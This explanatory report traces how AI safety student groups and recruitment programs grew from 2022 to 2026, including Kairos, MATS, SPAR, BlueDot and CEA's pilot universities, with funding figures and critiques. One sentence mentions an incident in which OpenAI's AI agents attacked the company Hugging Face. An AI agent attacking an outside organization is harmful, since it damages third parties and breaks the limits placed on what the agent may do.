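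### How many groups there were

| Date | Number | What the number covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | 16 | University groups with significant AI safety activities | *AI Safety University Groups* |
| November 2022 | About 30 | The same | *AI Safety University Groups* |
| October 2024 | About 70 | AI safety university groups | Covarrubias and Ovic |
| Autumn 2025 | Nearly 100 | The network of groups that Kairos supports | Kairos |

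In mid-2022, AI safety was still a sideline in student organizing. Universities had more than 80 effective altruism groups, and all but three of the groups on the 2022 list were at least partly effective altruism groups. Nine universities had just run AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course that Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, put together in January 2021. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Groups of four to six students met for an hour and a half each week, after about two and a half hours of reading. An effective altruism group could easily add the course to its existing program, and the Cambridge group would enroll students from other universities online.

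*AI Safety University Organizing* (Covarrubias and Ovic 2024) put the number of groups at about 70 in the month Covarrubias launched Kairos. A year later, Kairos claimed to have grown the network "from a few dozen to nearly 100" groups. Both statements can be true only if Kairos was counting just the groups it worked with. The total number of groups probably still grew fast in Kairos's first year, by about 40%.

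### Harvard and MIT

Students started the Harvard AI Safety Team in spring 2022. The semester before, organizers had handed out *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and held reading groups and weekly dinners. The founders emailed the people who had shown interest in AI safety, and nearly all of them joined. The group admitted only students who were considering a career in the field. Three months later it had more than 15 active members.

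The Harvard AI Safety Team met for two hours on Monday evenings, with dinner. Members spent about half of each meeting silently reading the same research papers and then discussed them, so everyone had done the reading without any homework. The founders thanked Juan Gil and Worldline for funding. The team credited much of its success to the previous semester's outreach. The founders had already found the first members by talking about existential risk, so the early membership doesn't show that a separate group reaches different people.

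The following autumn, the Harvard students and a new sister group, MIT AI Alignment, ran an introductory course. They advertised it through the mailing lists of advanced mathematics and computer science classes and asked members to message their friends. They presented AI safety mainly as an interesting technical problem. More than 230 people applied and about 130 enrolled, in 13 reading groups. ChatGPT came out near the end of the term, so it can't explain this demand.

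Only about 60 of the 130 were still attending by the end, and more people dropped out at MIT than at Harvard. The organizers suspected this was because MIT had a late start, no office, and fewer friends taking the course together. They had also put the material students liked most, on how researchers look inside neural networks, in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many had left. A policy course kept 14 of its 15 participants, though the group was small.

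According to the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment, more than a dozen organizers each worked over ten hours a week, several of them almost full time. The groups opened an office near Harvard's students, paired 20 students with research mentors and held two retreats for 85 people, with guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had helped revive the Stanford effective altruism group as a paid organizer, co-ran the retreats. Within a year of its founding, the Harvard group had much of what CEA had wanted in its Campus Centres, which CEA had just given up on building.

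Open Philanthropy then gave the Harvard and MIT groups far more money than most student groups received. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2023) lists $550,000 for the Harvard group in November 2023. Good Ventures lists another $612,470 a month later for MIT AI Alignment and its office, and Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024) adds $1,170,000 for both groups that October. The money went through the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a nonprofit that handles money and administration for the two groups. The three grants total $2,332,470, equal to about a third of what Open Philanthropy's fellowship spent from 2022 to 2024 on groups at about 120 universities. The fellowship was open to any university, but the largest known sums for AI safety groups went to two that had been on CEA's list of 17.

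MIT AI Alignment now offers an eight-week course that requires no background in AI and has no homework. It gives members 24-hour access to its office. The group claims more than 300 active members and 43 papers by members and alumni, while the university's club directory lists 127 members. Both counts could be right, because the group draws people from across Boston and the directory may include only those with an MIT account.

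### Berkeley's cheaper version

The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) started a reading group in autumn 2022. It then taught a student-led course and, in spring 2023, persuaded 12 researchers to supervise small research projects. The research program accepted 17 of 34 applicants from Berkeley and 21 of 62 from elsewhere. Berkeley students could earn academic credit through Stuart Russell, the group's faculty adviser. Participants new to AI safety also had to take the course.

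The organizers didn't ask anyone for money because they had little time and had heard that similar student programs had failed to get funding. They didn't mention FTX, which had collapsed a few months earlier. According to BASIS's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR)* (2023), they couldn't repay students' computing costs promptly, and one organizer did most of the work. Even so, 38 people did supervised research, about twice as many as the Harvard and MIT groups had matched with mentors the term before.

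Many AI safety researchers live near Berkeley, and Russell was willing to sponsor the group, two advantages that money can't easily replace. Open Philanthropy later recommended a $227,000 grant to the university itself to support BASIS, according to Good Ventures. The research program outgrew the campus and eventually moved to Kairos.

### How far from effective altruism?

An effective altruism group that already ran an AI safety course could keep it or let it become a separate club. The second happened quickly at Georgia Tech, where the effective altruism group was running AGI Safety Fundamentals in mid-2022 and Gaurav Sett founded the AI Safety Initiative that same year. More than 70 students now take part in the initiative's introductory program each semester, according to Georgia Tech.

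In August 2024 about 15 AI safety organizers met at a workshop and voted on a list of claims about running groups. They disagreed about whether to deliberately keep their distance from effective altruism. Some worried that its reputation would affect theirs, or that the association would keep away students curious about AI. Others valued the motivation that effective altruism gave members, and some people were organizing both an AI safety group and an effective altruism group. They were less divided about holding joint socials with the local effective altruism club, which nine thought was a bad idea and 3.5 thought was fine (some split their votes). One suggested compromise was to hold occasional joint events and otherwise let the two communities develop separately.

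The organizers had also changed their minds about how to advertise. *AI Safety University Groups* had recommended leaving "existential risk" out of publicity in order to seem more mainstream. By 2024, organizers favored mentioning catastrophic risks explicitly, by 9 votes to 0.5. But they voted 8 to 3.5 against a claim that they should be as truthful as possible in their outreach, even if that sounded "doomy". Rejecting that claim is awkward for groups that want members to reason honestly, although the wording mixed honesty with gloom, and some organizers may have been voting against the gloom. MIT AI Alignment has since become blunter than most groups. *About MAIA* describes it as a club for "people worried about human extinction due to AI".

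### From CEA to Kairos

The Centre for Effective Altruism supported these groups itself before deciding that another organization should do it. For two semesters it tried matching AI safety organizers with experienced mentors. It then hired Agustín Covarrubias to turn the work into an independent project. In April 2024 it advertised for a co-founder, offering $50 to $80 an hour for work through late July. Whether the job continued after that depended on the project getting funding.

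CEA gave two reasons for letting the work go. AI safety groups had mostly copied effective altruism groups, and there was early evidence that some of the methods didn't transfer well. CEA didn't say which ones. The silent reading and technical advertising at Harvard are plausible examples of what AI safety groups had to invent for themselves, though silent reading would work just as well in a course on poverty. CEA also thought that an independent organization could attract a wider range of organizers, because AI safety groups had no inherent link to effective altruism.

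Kairos took over the mentoring from CEA in the summer of 2024. Covarrubias and Topaz wrote when they announced Kairos that a new organizer worked with a mentor for about three weeks on the group's strategy and plans for the semester, and that most pairs continued until the semester ended. Open Philanthropy gave Kairos $886,285 for advising, workshops, residencies and mentoring, according to *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support*. Open Philanthropy continued to make grants directly to the groups, so an organizer might deal with Kairos about plans and Open Philanthropy about expenses such as food.

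That arrangement ended on 22 July 2025, when Open Philanthropy closed its program for student groups. It had long wanted to hand off its small grantmaking but had seen no clear candidate to fund AI safety groups. It now thought Kairos had a strong team and a good record with organizers. Kairos was only a year old, and Open Philanthropy was praising an organization it had funded, but there were few alternatives because CEA had deliberately left this work.

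### Pathfinder's terms

Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship, which combines the money and the mentoring, works as follows:

1. Each main organizer applies separately, in about an hour. For the autumn 2026 round, Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026) asked applicants to record answers to two questions, and Kairos made most decisions without an interview.
2. A new fellow's group gets $500 to start with, and the fellow then drafts a longer-term budget with a mentor's help.
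3. The mentor has usually run a group for at least a year. They talk for an hour a week for three weeks, and then monthly or so.
4. If the group has no legal entity of its own, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative issues a card with a spending limit, so the organizer doesn't have to receive grant money in a personal bank account.

Kairos expected to fund groups at about the same level as before. Experienced organizers who don't want a mentor can apply for funding alone. Undergraduates receive no pay, and only selected graduate students can get a stipend for their time. This continues the policy Open Philanthropy adopted in December 2024.

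Applicants can live in any country and run a group for undergraduates or graduate students. Topaz wrote in a call for applications that groups may focus on technical research, policy, security or the welfare of AI systems. Fellows must know enough to explain the main worries about AI to a beginner. This is much less demanding than the requirements for the Campus Specialist job, which makes sense because Pathfinder offers much less. Pathfinder's mentors may suit organizers better, though, because they are closer to the experienced advisers that CEA's groups team lacked in 2022.

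Kairos's mentoring program grew from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100 by 2026. In autumn 2025 Kairos listed 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, and by that November it had given out more than $1.4 million in grants. A student at Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil told Kairos that without the program his group probably wouldn't exist. Kairos picked that quotation for its website, so it isn't good evidence about the typical fellow, but a small grant and a few calls are more likely to matter in a place with no other AI safety organizations.

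### Fifty million dollars

Coefficient Giving had committed $50 million to Kairos by September 2026, more than seven times what Open Philanthropy's fellowship spent on student organizers and groups from 2022 to 2024. But the money also covers workshops, a research program, a residency for people who run projects, and a planned incubator for new organizations. Kairos hasn't published how much of it goes to student groups.

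Kairos's plans for the groups are the most ambitious since CEA's Campus Centres. It wants to pay regional organizers who each look after several groups, and to let organizers spend time with other groups to learn from them. It also wants to start more groups at top universities, and already funds another team to do this. In 2022, Bergal had listed several of these jobs as ones that nobody was responsible for.

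Student interest also rose. Kairos received 6,000 applications for its research program, up from 2,400 six months earlier (Kairos, 2026). Many applicants mentioned Anthropic's model Claude Mythos or the incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Kairos thought many of the extra applications were weaker, but that the number of strong ones had also grown.

Many people at these organizations believe powerful AI may arrive within a few years, which makes spending this much on students seem odd. CEA's staff conceded this in 2021, and Kairos worried about it too. Kairos first estimated that the best people in its programs would need one to three years to start having an impact, and it considered a major change of direction. It now estimates about five to nine months, and gives this as its reason for doing more for student groups.

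### How good is the five-to-nine-month estimate?

Kairos based the estimate on "different lines of evidence" that it didn't fully describe. It looked only at the participants it considered most promising, perhaps the top 10% in the research program and the top 30% in Pathfinder. Staff noticed that many of them were moving into AI safety unusually fast compared with earlier participants. They thought the main cause was a greater sense of urgency, and mentioned people who had dropped out of university or left well-paid jobs.

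This estimate has several problems. Some of the moves it describes, such as quitting a job to study full time, are only the start of preparing for useful work. Recent participants also tend to look fast, because someone who joined in autumn 2025 and needs three years won't appear in the results until 2028, while a classmate who needed six months already has. And if staff judged who was promising partly by how quickly people moved, the estimate would be short almost by definition. Kairos didn't say how it ruled that out.

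Kairos also searched for former participants with full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations. An AI agent looked people up online and staff checked each case by hand, finding around 80. Kairos called the count conservative and believed it deserved most of the credit for a large fraction of them, partly because many had no contact with any other AI safety program. This is better evidence than the time estimate because an outsider could in principle verify a job. By Kairos's own figures, more than 800 people had already taken part in its research program alone, so at most about one in ten had such a job. Many of the others were presumably still studying.

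Campus organizers estimate longer timelines for beginners. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* draws on the University of Chicago group, which gives first-year students their first research experience. That might save them about a year, but they would probably still need three years or more after that to reach an organization that does good research. A director of the Georgia Tech group said he ran it because he could do little directly in the next three to five years and would achieve more by persuading others.

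These estimates don't contradict Kairos's, because they are about different people. Kairos was describing its strongest participants, some of whom already had research skills or a career. Pathfinder's participants are organizers, so the estimate doesn't cover the students in their groups. Kairos's estimate is therefore a better argument for workshops and other programs for people who are nearly ready to switch than for expanding student groups, which mainly serve beginners.

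Some groups place members quickly. At Georgia Tech, more than 15 members found roles in AI safety in the 2025–26 academic year, according to Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*. They called it an outlier year and advised other organizers to look for talented people in the introductory course and invest heavily in them. The courses had more than 70 participants a semester, so there was about one placement for every nine course places that year, although some of the members placed must have joined earlier.

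### Could the groups speed up AI?

One reader of the announcement thought Kairos was taking on too much by starting so many projects at once, and warned it to be ready to fire people if it grew too quickly. Kairos was already hiring fast and wanted 18 staff by December, so the warning seems reasonable.

The other worry was that the people Kairos trains would help AI companies move faster. An AI safety group organizer who doesn't work for Kairos replied that Kairos screens applicants for their motives and also supports people going into policy. The organizer added that accidentally training one person who makes AI more capable would be worth it if the program also trained one who makes it safer, because far fewer people work on safety.

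The critic wasn't satisfied and gave an example. Suppose AI companies need one safety researcher for every nine people who make their systems more capable, and these capabilities staff are easy to hire because the pay is good. Safety researchers would then be the bottleneck, and each new one would let the companies use nine more capabilities staff. In that case, even a program that trained only safety researchers would speed up AI development.

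The disagreement is about whether companies would slow down or stop if they lacked safety staff. If they would go ahead anyway, the organizer is right and more safety researchers are an improvement. If they wouldn't, the critic has a point, and training people for government or independent research looks better than training them for the companies. The critic thought the field had a poor record of encouraging people to leave jobs in which they were making things worse, and wanted a robust program to do this, but nobody in the discussion named one.

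## What other recruitment routes did funders and organizations turn to?

By 2026 a student could get into AI safety without joining a campus group, or even having one at their university. Online courses, remote research projects, full-time fellowships and short workshops all accepted people directly.

| Route | Who runs it | Who can enter | How people get in | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Kairos | Undergraduates, graduate students and professionals, working remotely | Mentors choose among applicants to their projects | 6,000 applications for well over 500 expected places |
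| Online courses | BlueDot Impact | Anyone for the short introduction; engineers and early researchers for a project course | Free introduction, then programs for people further along | Current figures are hard to find |
| MATS | MATS Research | Technical and policy researchers, including some new to machine learning | Tests, scored applications, then selection by mentors | About 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for summer 2026 |
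| Global Challenges Project | Kairos | Mainly people who already know something about the risks | By application | Six workshops of about 30 people, June to November 2026 |

### Courses, remote projects and workshops

SPAR grew out of the Berkeley students' research program of 2023. Mentees work remotely on an experienced researcher's project for three months, at 5 to 20 hours a week, so students can take part alongside a degree. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, about 50% more than in the previous round. It encouraged people to apply even if they didn't match a project's criteria, because many past mentees hadn't met every requirement.

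That encouragement probably means less now that Kairos gets 6,000 applications in a round, up from 2,400. If each came from a different person, about one in ten or eleven applicants would get a place. Kairos has responded partly by automating much of its screening.

BlueDot Impact reaches people earlier, with a free 90-minute introductory course. It also runs longer courses, such as a five-week project course in May and June 2026. Each participant worked with an AI safety expert and published a write-up, according to *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint May 2026*, an events listing by the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker. BlueDot offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave a job and move into the field, so the largest sums are mostly for people who are already working, not undergraduates.

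The Global Challenges Project was already running student workshops when CEA was building its Campus Specialist program. Kairos took over the project in early 2026 and came to see short in-person workshops as the best way it knew to move people who already understood the issue into full-time work. It now also wants to run workshops for mid-career people and for people interested in biosecurity.

Workshops carry the same risk that Dave, the former president of the Columbia group, saw in retreats, which is that people may be persuaded in large part by the setting. Kairos reduces this risk by inviting people who have already encountered the ideas. But someone swept along by a good weekend would also change careers quickly, and Kairos's announcement includes no figures on how many participants switched or how many were still in the field a year later.

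### MATS, the expensive route

MATS pays people to do AI safety research full time under a mentor from an organization such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Redwood. Its autumn 2026 program lasts ten weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London. MATS (2026) said it was moving to three cohorts a year and looking for people whom traditional pipelines might miss, including technical researchers who had never worked on machine learning.

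The best account of how MATS selects participants is an unsigned analysis, apparently by MATS (2026), that is not on the MATS website. For summer 2026, MATS used a language model to screen applications and score those that passed. About 600 people then applied to particular mentors or groups of mentors, who ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 original applicants.

According to MATS, the winter 2027 program gives each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing, plus housing and food. For a cohort of 120, the stipends and computing alone would cost about $5.2 million, or three-quarters of what Open Philanthropy's fellowship spent on student groups from 2022 to 2024.

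MATS can defend its cost by noting that 75% of the fellows who finished before 2026 now work in the field. That figure is self-reported, and a program that rejects 17 of every 18 applicants will mostly admit people who were likely to do well anyway. Student groups cost little per member, but most of their members never take a job in the field.

Some people use several of these routes in turn. A commenter on the Forum post *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* thought people usually take an introductory course, try the paid fellowships to see whether they can get in directly, do an unpaid program such as SPAR, and then try the paid ones again. He expected most of them to be studying for a degree at the same time.

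*Where do AI safety fellows go?*, a LessWrong post based on LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, provides some evidence for this. It counted 13 people who went directly between SPAR and MATS. Only 33 of the 218 MATS fellows, or 15%, had done any other fellowship first. The true share may be higher, since people often leave less competitive programs off their profiles. Even so, most MATS fellows seem to have come from outside the sequence.

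### 80,000 Hours narrows its advice

80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would put its effort into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. It had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and its reasons for the shift, given in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), were mostly about timing. Staff thought AGI by 2030 was plausible and that there was limited time to influence it before governments settled laws and norms.

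80,000 Hours would keep its old articles online and still list other kinds of work on its job board, though with a higher bar. But it would do "little to no investigation" into careers unrelated to AI, and would do less to build the effective altruism movement. It acknowledged that this would leave other areas more neglected and suggested that new organizations could fill the gap.

Students were still part of the audience, but the change favored those who were nearly ready to work. 80,000 Hours (2025) raised its bar for advising, which cut the number of calls by about 20%, and began offering calls to talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon. Calls had already become harder to get, falling from about one for every four applications in 2022 to one for every seven in 2024. A first-year student who likes philosophy and hasn't chosen a field would fit well in a campus group, but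 isn't an obvious person for 80,000 Hours to seek out.

It also cut back its paid marketing, after spending $4.8 million in two and a half years on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships. The results had generally met its expectations, but a 2025 analysis found that the adverts weren't attracting its most promising users cheaply enough, much the same conclusion as the $11,000 test of 2017 had led to. The marketing team planned to put more into videos and into reaching Chinese students in English-speaking countries. A video about a scenario for rapid AI progress had over 5 million views by the time of the review. That was a far larger audience than any campus program could reach, though views are weak evidence of any effect on careers.

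Effective altruism groups probably lost more from 80,000 Hours' pivot to AI than AI safety groups did. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved, more than named anything else. A student interested in global health would now find fewer new articles there on the subject. *80000 hours pivots to AI*, written by someone who described themselves as young and new, said the change might be justified but expressed wariness about how little input others had been given.

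### The shortage of generalists

In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation, an AI safety hub with office space, argued that the field's shortage of generalists was now worse than its shortage of researchers. By generalists they meant people who can run programs, manage staff, raise or give away money, or start organizations. They estimated that more than 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, while about seven programs for other kinds of work would train around 300.

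They had also talked to about 30 senior people at AI safety organizations. Research jobs often attracted dozens of qualified applicants. Other jobs might attract hundreds of applicants but five or fewer who met the basic requirements.

Those requirements included strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety, which rules out most experienced managers. Part of the shortage is therefore of people already in the field. Kairos and Constellation anticipated this. They thought organizations could hire accountants and lawyers from outside, but that program managers needed to know the field well enough to spot opportunities an outsider would miss. This is plausible for someone choosing which projects to start, but less so for someone organizing housing and travel for a workshop. An organization that requires this knowledge for every post will keep finding too few candidates.

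Kairos also had an interest in the conclusion, since it runs programs for generalists and was about to hire many of them. It said that generalists were harder to find, but did not strongly claim that they did more good than researchers.

The usual way to become a generalist had been to run a strong student group and then hope to be hired. But most organizers in Kairos's Pathfinder program still intend to become researchers. Pathfinder and a few places on another fellowship together led to perhaps 5 to 10 field-building hires a year.

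Kairos and Constellation launched the Generator Residency in response. For about three months from June 2026, it gave 15 to 30 people office space, mentors and a budget to design and run their own project, such as a conference or a travel grants program. The organizers hoped that within a year they would place most of the participants who wanted jobs, so it is too early to judge the results.

Other organizations also started or planned programs for founders. MATS opened a track for founders and field-builders with its autumn cohort, aimed at what it called "entrepreneurial generalists". BlueDot runs a program for founders, including those who don't yet have an idea. Kairos plans to open an incubator for new organizations in early 2027.

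### The grants to city and national groups

CEA's Community Building Grants had been paying some of these generalists since 2018. After the university grants ended, the program supported professional organizers of city and national groups. In 2026 CEA moved evaluation of these grants to EA Funds, which it had spun off in 2020 and taken back in the summer of 2025. Groups that already had grants could keep receiving them, but new groups had to apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund instead.

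The bigger change was that CEA ended most of its other help to grantees. It stopped its regular check-ins and wound down their retreat in its existing form, while the grantees took over their coordination calls and online chat. CEA's *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* (2026) explains that staff had wanted a standard model they could copy in many places, as they had done with conferences, but couldn't find one because the best groups worked in different ways and depended heavily on their leaders. Staff had also concluded that the large majority of the program's value came from the money.

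CEA had reached a similar point with its focus universities in 2022, when organizers rated its help below the help they got from others. This time, some grantees had asked for more support. CEA expected that ending its support would make good organizers harder to recruit and keep, though it didn't know by how much. The first organizers had complained of too little support, and CEA may well hear the same complaints again.

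A month after CEA announced the change in March, Kairos and Constellation listed the loss of old entry points as one reason generalists were scarce, though they didn't name the grants. Existing organizers kept their funding, but the program remained closed to new applicants who might have learned to run an organization by running a city group.

### Do open applications help students outside elite universities?

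They remove one barrier, but there are no good figures on whether the people who get in come from a wider range of universities. None of the four programs seems to publish where its participants studied. MATS applicants have been analyzed by gender, race and level of education, but not by university.

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from SPAR's first round, when it was still a Berkeley program. It accepted half of its Berkeley applicants and about a third of the others. The Berkeley students may have been better prepared, and SPAR has changed a great deal since. It now runs remotely, so students can take part from universities that CEA would never have put on its list, but this doesn't show how many of them get in.

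MATS's selection process gives some reason to think that contacts matter as much as a university's name. According to the unsigned analysis, references from people at AI safety organizations were the most informative type. They only modestly predicted mentors' later ratings of fellows, and most of that predictive power came from overlap with other information in the application. The analysis still recommended showing these references more clearly to the people making the final choice.

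A student at Berkeley or Oxford can meet such a referee at a talk or a dinner, but a student in a city with no AI safety organizations may have to get into SPAR first, which is now hard. Kairos is piloting Talent Commons, a shared database through which organizations can find people who took part in one another's programs. It could help a strong SPAR mentee from a little-known university by making their record visible to many employers at once, but it wouldn't help applicants SPAR rejected.

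The analysis also found, in three cohorts, that a standard coding test helped predict who got into MATS but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them. Dropping the test, as the analysis recommended, would remove an obstacle that had little to do with research ability. But if mentors then rely more on references and publications, students with well-connected supervisors may gain the most.

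The workshops are more openly selective. A job advertisement on an unofficial copy of Kairos's website described the Global Challenges Project as a platform for "top university students". Some fellows also come from campus groups. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows*, a list of participants in another research fellowship, includes a lead organizer of the Georgia Tech group and someone who had worked with the Berkeley group.

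MATS could answer much of the question by publishing the share of its applicants and fellows from each university, without naming anyone. Those figures could be compared with Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, in which 44% of respondents had been undergraduates at one of the world's top 15 universities.

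## Did selective lists of universities return after 2024?

Selective lists of universities returned in July 2024, when CEA began giving extra help to effective altruism groups at ten universities, all from its 2021 list of 17. A different kind of list appeared in July 2026, when a team that Kairos funds named 36 American universities and colleges without an AI safety group. CEA had used its 2021 list to decide which student groups could ask it for a paid organizer, but neither of the newer lists controlled access to money in that way.

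### Why effective altruism groups went back to CEA

CEA was already running its pilot when it regained responsibility for funding effective altruism groups. In the December 2024 post that ended undergraduate stipends, Rose also announced that Open Philanthropy would stop accepting applications from these groups at the end of the month. From January 2025, they had to apply to CEA.

Rose gave several reasons. His team was making grants in more areas than in mid-2022, and it wanted to pass its small grant programs to other organizations where it could. Funding student groups well took a lot of energy. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main backer, also wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies, though Rose called the connection indirect and said Good Ventures wasn't leaving this area. CEA was a good fit because it already mentored organizers and ran retreats for them, so its staff would hear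 about problems that someone reading applications would probably miss.

The point about contact with organizers is the most convincing, because Open Philanthropy's staff had worried since 2022 that they couldn't give organizers enough attention. But CEA's Uni Groups Team was small, with the equivalent of fewer than three full-time people in December 2024.

The new money was also less flexible. Open Philanthropy had given groups a budget to spend largely as they liked, while the Centre for Effective Altruism set amounts for particular expenses. In the four months from July 2024, CEA made grants totaling $41,163 to 23 groups, or about $1,800 each, and it expected to make more once Open Philanthropy withdrew. That summer it also took over paying the two remaining full-time organizers. Anyone else who wanted to organize an effective altruism group full-time had to email CEA, which was deciding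 how to handle such posts as part of its plans for the pilot universities.

The change left some clubs without an obvious funder. When Saul Munn asked what would happen to forecasting clubs, CEA said it understood that Open Philanthropy would treat them like AI safety groups and keep funding them. Seven months later, Open Philanthropy closed the whole program. It had welcomed forecasting clubs in 2022, but a club that students run in their spare time fits none of the funding routes that Coefficient Giving now offers.

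### The ten pilot universities

The pilot was a longer, more intensive version of the mentoring that CEA offered to groups everywhere. It began with 15 organizers from ten groups, at Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. Each organizer started with a mentor in July, while other groups started in late August. CEA also held a planning retreat in Boston that August and arranged a workshop for November on what to do with students after the introductory course.

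Organizers rated the retreat 9.6 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend it, and their average motivation to organize rose from 7.2 to 8.4. Such ratings are weak evidence of a program's effect on students, since organizers had also rated CEA's accelerator highly in 2022. CEA had slightly better evidence by October, when most of the groups had more people signing up for the introductory course than a year earlier, and almost all had at least 20.

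The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) defined "top universities" as places where an unusually high share of graduates become "influential leaders, thinkers, and philanthropists". This was much the same test as in 2021. CEA said such universities existed worldwide, but all ten of its choices were American or British.

CEA left out seven universities that had been on its earlier list: Brown, Caltech, Georgetown, the London School of Economics, Princeton, Swarthmore and the University of Hong Kong. Brown's omission is surprising because CEA had added it in 2021 for its group's strong record. CEA didn't explain the individual choices. It may have wanted groups whose current organizers seemed ready for more help, in which case the ten it chose are a poor guide to what it thought of the other seven universities.

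The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) wanted at least ten groups at top universities to be "operating at an exceptional level" by June 2027, matching or beating the Stanford group of 2020 and the Cambridge group of 2021. In its announcement, CEA said only that it would consider expanding after seeing what it learned from the ten. But in *Strategy Lead*, its advertisement for someone to lead the pilot, CEA described its vision as thriving groups at the top 20 or so universities by 2027, which would be a longer list than the one it abandoned in 2022.

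It also set a goal for 2025–26 that at least seven of the ten groups should have strong succession plans, with the next organizers already identified. That seems sensible because student groups often collapse when their leaders graduate.

### How the pilot differed from the 2021 program

| | Focus universities, 2021 | Pilot universities, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| List | 17 universities in the United States, Britain and Hong Kong | 10 universities in the United States and Britain |
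| Staffing | At least two full-time organizers wanted at each | 15 organizers in total, each with a mentor |
| Pay | From $66,900 to $80,000 for a new American specialist, with two years guaranteed | None offered as part of the pilot; some organizers could get Open Philanthropy stipends until the end of 2024 |
| Goal for each group | Eight people a year starting careers on major problems | Eight people a year becoming highly engaged |
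| Subject | Effective altruism or a single cause | Effective altruism, without favoring a cause |

CEA kept the number eight, in the looser of the two senses it had used in 2021, but now expected student groups to reach it with far less labor. In 2024, the average group in the pilot had one and a half organizers, and most organizers were presumably still studying for a degree.

The best-paid job connected with the pilot was Strategy Lead, a remote position working with all the groups. It would pay an experienced person in the United States $106,667 to $128,143 a year, including pension contributions. In 2021, by contrast, CEA had planned to spend most of its money on people at the universities. The new arrangement costs much less and avoids the awkwardness of paying a student to run a club, but it makes the groups depend on volunteers again. CEA had built the Campus Specialist program partly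 because it thought relying on volunteers left too much to chance.

CEA considered reviving some of the old plans. It was interested in campus rooms that groups could share with clubs devoted to a particular cause, and it was considering larger grants and ways to make organizing a more attractive long-term career. It didn't commit to any of these, which is understandable after a program that promised multi-million-dollar budgets closed within a year.

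CEA emphasized careful thinking more in 2024 than in 2021, when it had promoted the Campus Specialist job mostly on ambition and growth. It argued that students in a principles-first group can test their ideas and change their minds, and it wanted the groups to teach them to seek the truth even when it's unwelcome.

One of CEA's goals for 2025–26 was for at least two groups to be good examples of both building a community and "fostering good epistemics" (sound habits of forming beliefs). CEA also warned organizers not to pursue its numerical goals naively.

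That warning was needed, because CEA could count course graduates and conference attendance but had no comparable measure of whether anyone was reasoning better. An organizer short of time will probably work on what CEA counts. The former Columbia president, whose university was one of the ten, had described something like this in 2023.

### The team lead's doubts

Joris Pijpers, who led the University Groups Team and ran the pilot, commented under the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announcement that most of the talented people the movement would want "are just not at these few institutions". He thought that many altruistic and driven people never get the chance to act on their motives because of poverty or poor education. He often felt sad that so few people had such outsized opportunities to shape the world. These were his own views, not CEA's official position.

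He still thought the pilot was right. His team couldn't fix global inequality, so it had to choose among the people it could reach, and students at these universities were likely to have more influence than most. This argument relies on the advantages a Harvard degree brings rather than on students' talent, so it would hold even if a good state university had just as many brilliant students. I think it is a more honest case for a short list than the talent argument, though some of those advantages come from the same unfairness that made Pijpers uneasy.

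Pijpers said the pilot felt different from earlier work with top universities because the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) now had firm support in place for groups everywhere, and because his team was asking which parts of the pilot it could extend to other groups. Neither was entirely new, since in 2021 CEA had also supported groups broadly and hoped to copy its best experiments.

In 2021 CEA had expanded targeted and broad support at the same time, which its head of groups later regretted. By 2024, however, the general program had been running for some time. From May to October the pilot took about 20% of the team's time, compared with at least 30% for broad support. That was a large share for ten groups, given that the broad programs reached hundreds of organizers, but it was much less than the half that focus universities had once taken.

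The two kinds of support competed for staff. The Uni Groups Team dropped its winter retreat and summer internship partly to free time for hiring, including the search for someone to lead the pilot. The pilot's organizers had already attended their own retreat.

### What happened to the pilot in 2025 and 2026

The pilot continued and grew. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, published figures for the pilot groups and for the other groups that CEA supported:

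| | Pilot groups, 2024 | Pilot groups, 2025 | Other groups, 2024 | Other groups, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended introductory events | 205 | 638 | About 1,000 | About 1,500 |
| Finished an introductory course | 113 | 235 | About 650 | About 700 |
| Highly engaged members | 36 | 84 | About 200 | About 275 |

CEA overstated some of the growth. It reported increases of 209% in pilot course graduates and 233% in highly engaged members, but the actual increases were 108% and 133%. CEA's percentages are roughly the 2025 figures as percentages of the 2024 ones. It appears to have made the same mistake with highly engaged members at other groups, reporting an increase of 135% when the actual increase was about 38%.

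The corrected growth is still impressive, but some of it must have come from adding groups. CEA added groups to both programs during 2025 and didn't say how many each then had. Eighty-four highly engaged members would average just over eight per group if there were still ten pilot groups, and fewer if there were more.

In 2025 the groups at the pilot universities had 36 highly engaged members for every 100 people who finished the course, while the other groups had about 39. In 2024 the pilot groups had 32 and the others had 31. By this rough comparison, students at the most selective universities don't seem to have become highly engaged more readily than others.

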